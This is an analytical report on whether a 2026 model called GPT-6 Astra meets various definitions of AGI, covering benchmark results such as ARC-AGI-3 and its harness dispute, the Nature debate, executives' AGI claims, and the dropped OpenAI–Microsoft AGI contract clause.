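As Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the 2023 scale placed the leading language models at Emerging AGI. The level that best matches older ideas of AGI was Competent AGI, which no public system had reached. GPT-6 Astra can do far more than the chatbots of 2023, so if they were Emerging AGI, it is too.

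It is much harder to say whether Astra is also a Competent AGI. OpenAI reports that it solved about 98% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is far beyond most people who are good at mathematics. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists much lower scores on other tests, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench. These low scores don't show that Astra is worse than the median skilled adult, who might score even lower. To decide, someone would have to test skilled adults on a wide range of tasks.

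The percentiles deal well with vagueness of degree because they set exactly how good a system must be. They do not reduce vagueness of combination, since somebody still has to decide which tasks make up a wide range.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers addressed part of this problem with a framework that divides cognition into ten abilities, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a broad sample of adults, then build a profile of each system showing where it falls in the human range for each ability. If a system did better than most adults on nine abilities and far worse on the tenth, people would still have to decide whether to call it an AGI. No profile of Astra appears to have been published.

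### A score against a well-educated adult

In "A Definition of AGI" (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of cognitive abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

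There are ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and only a system that scores 100% has matched the adult. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
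| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals depend heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 44%. If reading and writing counted for 30%, mathematics for another 30%, and the other eight abilities for 5% each, it would rise to about 79%. But the requirement for AGI stays the same as long as every ability has some weight, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks on all ten.

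Some people would not meet the requirement to match a well-educated adult. Henry Molaison would have lost most of the points for storing long-term memories, and a blind professor would lose the points for visual processing, but people would not deny that they had general intelligence. So a machine that scores below 100% may still be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

A high total score can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They warn that developers can make up for such a gap by giving a model a very long context, so that it can reread what it can't remember.

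Astra appears to have no published total, and GPT-5's total is a poor substitute because OpenAI's models improved so much in the following year. To measure Astra's memory, testers would also have to decide whether to count notes and summaries that other software keeps for it.

### Learning unfamiliar games

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This follows Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning. A system that is very good at everything it was trained for could therefore still fail to meet this definition.

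ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. In one, the player moves through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games assume only the kind of basic knowledge that Chollet allowed in his earlier puzzles.

ARC Prize measured how quickly people learn the games by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. In one run, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

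ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, and thought a machine might need far more trial and error than a person even when it solved a game. Methods that simply try everything still need far more. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

Astra was much less efficient in its use of money. That run cost $17,332 and covered only some of the benchmark's 135 environments, so each one cost more than $128 on average. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

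Chollet's definition is about experience, so the number of actions is the better measure for it. But that number covers only experience gained inside the game. His formula also divides by the useful knowledge a system already had. A person who had played thousands of similar games would need fewer actions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's training resembled these games.

### Two scores for the same model

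ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what the model sees and remembers. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and summarises long conversations so that the model can continue.

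ARC Prize varied how much reasoning Astra did and published the scores on a set of games that it does not release to the public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

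*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains how a harness could have such a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

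When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because it trains its models and runs them in its products this way.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. It now publishes both kinds of score.

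Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to rely on Astra should care about the system OpenAI sells, which includes the software that preserves its reasoning, but comparing models from several companies requires testing them all under the same conditions. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly unless she took very good notes, and her score would show how well she coped with the forgetting.

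A set of weights cannot play a game without software to show it the screen and pass on its moves, so every score belongs to a model together with a harness, not to the model alone. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, called PRO-LONG, that let Astra write and run its own programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools.

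Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

Astra's 62.7% is not necessarily below human level, because 100% is a much higher standard than average human performance. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of the environments, but the score also depends on how many actions a player uses. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This does not show that Astra beat the average person under the Standard harness, because Astra's score comes from other games and OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure.

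ARC Prize does not treat a nearly perfect score as proof of AGI. It said so when it launched the benchmark, well before any model came close, so it did not raise the standard in response to Astra. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. It calls Astra a major milestone but does not claim it is AGI.

### The verdicts side by side

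The table applies each definition to GPT-6 Astra. It lists ARC-AGI-3 separately from ARC Prize's definition of AGI because the definition requires more than doing well at the benchmark's games.

| Definition or test | Threshold | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not measured | OpenAI gave no GDPval score at launch, and GDPval covers only part of the work |
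| Levels of AGI, Emerging | At least equals unskilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes | Weaker chatbots already had this rating in 2023 |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | At least equals the median skilled adult on most such tasks | Not measured | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults on a wide enough range |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 framework | None, only a profile of ten abilities | Not measured | No profile appears to exist |
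| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Not measured | GPT-5 scored 57%, and no total for Astra appears to exist |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Near-perfect score | Yes | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Near-perfect score | No | 62.7% |
| ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not measured | The games cover a small part of what people can learn |

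Most of the verdicts are "not measured", so the published results do not justify a confident claim that Astra meets or fails these definitions. Some gaps would be easy to fill. OpenAI could run GDPval on Astra, and Hendrycks and colleagues could score it on their ten abilities. ARC Prize's definition covers every human skill, so no finite set of tests could show that a system meets it. A single clear failure could show that a system doesn't, and a model with no body fails if physical skills such as swimming count.

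A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, judged it against a longer list of proposed tests. The society found that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. Those results allow a reasonable guess about Astra, but GPT-4.5's success in the game depended on instructions to play a particular character, so a newer model might not pass under different instructions.

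The Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. A company's systems may together meet a definition of AGI even if no single system does.

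Another test on the Society's list comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They proposed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours and writing books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so failing is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

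Aguilera Briones examined how one claim fares under several definitions in a preprint released in June 2026. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The preprint groups definitions by what they measure, and compares their verdicts:

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passes |
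| Place on a scale of capability | Does not pass |
| Profile of mental abilities | Does not pass |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Does not pass |
| Ability to replace human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a yes-or-no matter | Refuses to give one |

Aguilera Briones argues that the claim persuades people by combining an easy requirement with a demanding comparison. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nearly full marks for general knowledge. Someone could therefore say that it matched a well-educated adult on many tasks, even though its total across all ten abilities was 57%.

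This exercise shows that a claim can depend on an unstated choice of definition, but it is weak evidence about how many definitions any real system meets. Aguilera Briones devised the claim, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that other people need to repeat the exercise independently. The evidence also came from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on an earlier ARC benchmark solved 24% of the private problems. Someone who repeated the exercise with Astra's results would at least need new reasons for the verdict on learning.

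The preprint also recommends recording who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, and who can check or change it. This matters for the charter's definition because OpenAI wrote it and also builds the systems that people judge by it. That is a good reason to have someone other than OpenAI assess the systems, though it does not make the definition wrong.

### The exchange in *Nature*

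In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current AI systems already have human-level intelligence. They thought people often ask more of machines than of one another. A person can have general intelligence without being free of mistakes or good at every subject, and they applied the same standard to machines. They required only sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and cited success in the Turing test among their evidence.

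Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied, also in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments. They also argue that language models only approximate intelligence statistically, and that good benchmark results do not show otherwise.

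In Chalmers's test, people restate a disagreement without the disputed word to see what they still disagree about. Without the word "AGI", the two sides still seem to disagree about how well models cope when conditions change. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the problem. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to do well on the tests and could not be trusted with patients. Researchers can check for this problem in each new model by testing it on altered cases.

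The two sides could also investigate how models handle uncertainty. In a study of news sources described in the reply, language models' final reliability ratings often matched people's. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave confident ratings. This difference would matter to anyone relying on the ratings, whether or not they call the models AGI.

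Some of the reply's other evidence is weaker. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a capable system could have little effect on productivity if firms were slow to adopt it. It also cites studies from 2023 to show that the best systems can do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, but models have improved greatly since then.

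Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came out seven months after the exchange. They count against any claim that language models always fail at new tasks, because Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people needed. They are much less informative about work such as medicine, where the goal may be unclear and the rules can change.

The charge of redefinition is mostly about the word "AGI". A search of old papers might show that Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about what researchers used to mean by it. Chen and colleagues could accept this and still prefer their own definition. Readers would then need to remember that a machine may be an AGI in the new sense but not in the old one.

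The claim that models only approximate intelligence is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support it with a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but nobody concludes that they can reason as flexibly as people. The experiment is a good warning against inferring a broad ability from one impressive result. But people know that pigeons' abilities are limited because pigeons have been seen to fail at other things.

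A machine might handle new problems as well as a person does, recover from its mistakes and report its uncertainty accurately. If the critics still said that it only approximated intelligence, they would be objecting to how it produced its answers, as people do with Block's machine. Chen and colleagues might agree with every detail of how the machine works and still call it intelligent, and more testing would not settle that disagreement.

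This objection also fits badly with Legg and Hutter's definition, which the critics cite to show what intelligence meant before people weakened it. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence entirely by what an agent achieves, and accepted that an agent could score well by following a table. Their definition supports the demand for success in a wide range of environments, but not the demand for the right kind of process.

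### Odd failures and high scores

Marcus introduced the longer reply with an example of what he called a ridiculous AI failure. Critics often use such examples to argue that a system has no real intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject that inference in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They argue that it relies on a linear model, which places every intelligent thing on a single scale from less to more intelligent.

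Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are a great many of both, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. One very stupid mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, therefore doesn't rule out human-level ability with other goals. It would if intelligence were linear, because a system that failed at something far below human level could not have reached human level.

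On this nonlinear model, confusing the strawberry with the poodle shows only that the system has a blind spot. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it in ways too small for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were often responding consistently to real image features that people can't see. Humans have their own blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes them as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

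The same reasoning limits what a high score can show. A language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having the other abilities that go with such a score in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people aren't used to. They expect even very capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious.

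They also argue that no single score could measure general intelligence without arbitrary choices, because equally plausible ways of weighting the tasks can give very different results. The Artificial Analysis index is a small example. It ranks Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on building interactive 3D scenes and on a test of planning for robots. Giving those two tests enough weight would reverse the order.

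Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far if they mean that people can never rank two systems. Astra may outrank the chatbots of 2023 whatever weight each ability gets, as the orangutan outranked the bumblebee in the worked example. Their objection is strongest against comparisons between AI systems and people, because each has large advantages over the other.

Odd failures still matter under the nonlinear model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that one failure, or a few, cannot show that a system lacks general intelligence. Failures across many unrelated tasks would be good evidence that a system is narrow, and failure to apply a skill after a small change would be good evidence that it had learned less than its score suggested. A single kind of failure can also rule out a particular use. If a hospital found that a model misread one common type of scan, it would have good reason not to use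 the model for those scans, however intelligent the model was in other respects.

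## Public claims of AGI and the contracts that depend on the word

Within a week of GPT-6 Astra's release, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here, though published results can't show whether the model meets most definitions of AGI. Twenty years earlier, the term was used mainly by a small group of researchers to name their goal.

### From a research aim to an announcement

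These researchers thought their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says they were reacting to single-purpose projects such as Deep Blue. They used "AGI" for the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, thought the term was unfair to everyone else because it implied work on "narrow" problems was frivolous. Some of that narrow work later helped make machines more capable.

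"General" therefore meant the opposite of "narrow" and did not require human-level ability. Toner quotes an early definition by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, under which a program must be able to solve a variety of problems in different domains and control itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". The definition does not mention matching human performance, but it includes feelings, which most later definitions leave out.

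People then came to expect a narrower range of abilities from AGI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Mitchell says that people stopped including physical tasks when robots kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

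Meanwhile, people came to expect more of AGI. Goertzel and his colleagues always expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", but they called what would follow artificial superintelligence. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, finds that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether a machine is conscious. OpenAI's own definitions add to the confusion because they exclude a machine that is exactly as good as people at everything. Its charter requires systems that "outperform" humans, and elsewhere it has described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

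Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman within a narrow domain, while the first large language models were barely articulate despite being general. People who merge the two dimensions can take a superhuman result in one subject as evidence of general ability.

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used this distinction to argue in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was already here, mainly because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The models could discuss many topics, work in many languages and follow new instructions. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very poor by later standards but that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

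Agüera y Arcas has since argued that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. To predict the next word well, a model must learn a great deal about the world, and its users can then ask it for almost anything. He accepts that people are different, since someone who loses the ability to speak through brain damage may still play chess and compose music.

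This is a good argument that language models are general in the original sense, but it requires generality to be more independent of performance level than it is. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, would also reply to anything a user typed. An open-ended range of requests counts only if the replies are good often enough, and somebody has to decide how good and how often. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects on different grounds, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less.

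### The claims of 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, twice announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Popularity shows that people find a product useful or interesting, but it doesn't show that the product has general intelligence.

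TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang had called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless before his second announcement. Then in September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Revell (2026) gives the same figures in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The number of chips is evidence of how much the training cost, but not of what the model can do. TechRadar's writer thought Huang was trying to sell more chips. He may well have been, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't show that it is false.

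Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. At a briefing on Astra he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on this model as the start of AGI. In an interview he went further, saying that for him personally, "I do think we're there". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed, and its result on ARC-AGI-3. The AGI Society notes that neither he nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

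That makes the claims hard to answer, and researchers who tried had to supply their own definitions. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but Brockman could accept that and still say the AGI era has begun, because he never claimed Astra could do everything a child can.

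Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans a system must be "generally smarter" than, at what, and with which tools. She also objected to the charter's reliance on economic value, which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Unpaid care for a sick parent, for example, might be given no value. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, since there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a definition is a reason to withhold judgment, so it also counts against a confident denial.

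Even within OpenAI, people talk about AGI differently. Chief executive Sam Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". On 1 December he said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

By then some people were claiming superintelligence, not just AGI. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk responded on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk did not say which model he meant. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although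 most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

The proof, which mathematicians were still checking, would show extraordinary mathematical ability if it holds. LeCun's point is about breadth, so the two men were partly arguing about different things. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to connect mathematical ability and breadth. In *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he says that models no longer lack the intelligence to far surpass people in every field, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This assumes that acquiring know-how is separate from intelligence, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, which makes acquiring know-how the main part of it.

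### Raising the bar and lowering it

People who make these claims and people who doubt them accuse each other of changing the standard. Sceptics have done this before. When programs beat people at chess and Go, and later learned to hold conversations, some people decided each time that the task had never needed intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect.

Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* treats the AI effect as part of a wider pattern. A sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being or machine lacks an ability. When one does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic calls it imitation and keeps the original view. Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. Her 1773 book included a statement by eighteen prominent men that she had written it, because many readers would not otherwise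 have believed she had.

Gilestro asks sceptics to name a criterion that would change their minds, and sets three demands for it. It must be operational, so that someone could run the test and measure the result. It must be consistent, so that meeting it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and it must not be deliberately set above human ability. The sceptic must also fix it in advance and accept the result. These demands are fair, and they apply equally to people who announce AGI. The table gives rough verdicts.

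| Proposed sign | Operational | Consistent | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Genuine understanding", with no test named | No | Nobody can tell | No |
| Learning to drive in about 20 hours (LeCun) | Yes | No, since a blind person can be intelligent | Yes, he had used the example for years |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Mostly | No, hardly any person could do eight | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Only with an agreed list of work | No, nobody outperforms others at most work | Yes, since 2018 |
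| Brockman's feeling that "we're there" | No | Nobody can tell | No |

A definition can fail one demand without being faulty. The charter's definition was meant to describe machines that would transform the economy, which nobody expects one person to do, so it fails only as a test of whether something is intelligent.

The demand for consistency needs more care than Gilestro gives it. A test score predicts other abilities in people that it may not predict in a machine, so a sceptic can give the machine's score less weight without being prejudiced. But if machines with high scores turned out to have those other abilities too, the sceptic would have to stop discounting the machines' scores.

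Questioning a result is also different from explaining it away. One of Gilestro's examples is GPT-4's reported place in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later disputed the performance itself, which anyone can check. He found that the figure came from comparing GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had already failed, and that GPT-4 ranked nearer the 62nd percentile against first-time test takers.

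Gilestro also says that scientists kept adjusting their criteria as New Caledonian crows did more. Some did, but the discovery that wild crows bend sticks anyway was a good reason to treat Betty's hook as weaker evidence.

The same kind of discovery justifies revising a test for machines. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue later won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second. People could conclude that chess was a poor test of intelligence without redefining intelligence, because the machine had passed without the broad ability the test was meant to detect. Anyone could confirm this by giving it another task.

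Suppose 20 programs pass a reasoning test, and researchers then give each one altered problems that it could not have memorised. If 18 solve them, the test is good. If only 5 do, a program that passes the test has a 25% chance of being able to reason, and researchers should replace the test even if the company whose program has just passed objects. They should also name the new test before the next program is assessed. A sceptic who drops a test has given no reason for the change unless they show that a program passed it without being able to reason.

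The charge that companies lower the bar for AGI is hard to prove, because it requires showing that a company gave up an earlier, higher bar. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI's charter has kept the same definition since at least March 2019. When Brockman launched Astra, he announced the result without applying any definition, so he did not replace the charter's with an easier one. Dropping physical tasks from AGI did lower the bar, but Mitchell describes that as a change across the field, made because robots were disappointing.

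OpenAI has not always had an interest in claiming to have achieved AGI. For several years, declaring AGI would have affected its largest investor, and the company had to consider what the word meant in a contract.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would exclude AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is a vague basis for deciding who owns a product worth billions.

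In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more exact definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the systems also had to outperform humans at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold protected Microsoft for years.

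This is an explication, and it suits its purpose, since investors mainly want to know when they will have received their return. But it has little to do with intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody concluded that its advertising software was an AGI. The threshold is also not fully exact, because the reported wording concerns systems that *can* generate the profits, and the two companies could have disagreed about whether a system met that condition long before it earned the money.

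In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they did not publish the definition the panel would use. Microsoft (2025) set out what would depend on the panel's verdict. The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
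|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models made after AGI | To 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None, the licence is non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

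To use invented figures, if OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year, a verdict from the panel one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The experts would have had to apply a word with no agreed boundary, knowing that one company would gain that much and the other would lose it. Both companies would have had to accept the answer, but the panel would have been deciding how to use a word, as astronomers did when they voted on Pluto.

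The April announcement does not mention AGI. It makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone, and that the immediate cause of the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI, and that there is no longer a panel to confirm it.

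Two months earlier, both companies had said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Brockman made his remarks about the AGI era four months after the new terms. By then he could call a model AGI without starting a dispute with Microsoft, though nothing suggests that he had been waiting for the new terms.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

The clause also gave Musk a reason to argue that OpenAI had already built AGI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company in early 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He argued, among other things, that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore "expressly outside the scope" of the exclusive licence that Microsoft had held since September 2020.

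Musk's main evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was that it reasoned better than the average human. The Decoder answered that reasoning was GPT-4's weakness on some tests. Musk made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know firsthand. He also alleged that OpenAI's board, which had to decide whether the company had reached AGI, could no longer do so independently. The board's members had changed after Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and Musk called the new ones "ill equipped by design" for the decision in a passage of the complaint reprinted by Reason. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported.

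Musk withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court a few months later. He asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void or, if not, to decide whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and their successors were AGI and therefore outside the licence. According to the relevant paragraphs, printed in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, the defendants denied that they were. A judge would have had to choose a definition of AGI to rule on the second request.

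The case went to trial on other grounds. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claims that OpenAI had broken an express contract, but let him argue that its conduct had implied one, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. The jury considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and enriched itself unjustly, and whether Microsoft had helped. In May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The claim against Microsoft also failed, Local News Matters reports. The judge adopted the verdict, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

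The jury did not rule on the merits of the complaint (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle what "AGI" meant in the licence. The suit does show how much people's use of the word depends on what they stand to gain. In 2024 the company wanted a high bar for AGI and its opponent wanted a low one, but in 2026 the company's president said that AGI was here.

### Dropping the word, keeping it or replacing it

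Toner thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She describes three people who believe they are discussing the same thing, but one means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with some software tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain and is conscious. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and want researchers to stop treating AGI as their goal, state specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead, and let more people help choose those goals.

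Replacing the goal of AGI with a list of separate aims could leave out breadth, which was what the researchers of the 1990s cared about. Giving up the word would also weaken promises that contain it. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. The promise is vague because "AGI" is vague, but without the word, nothing would trigger it until OpenAI wrote a new condition.

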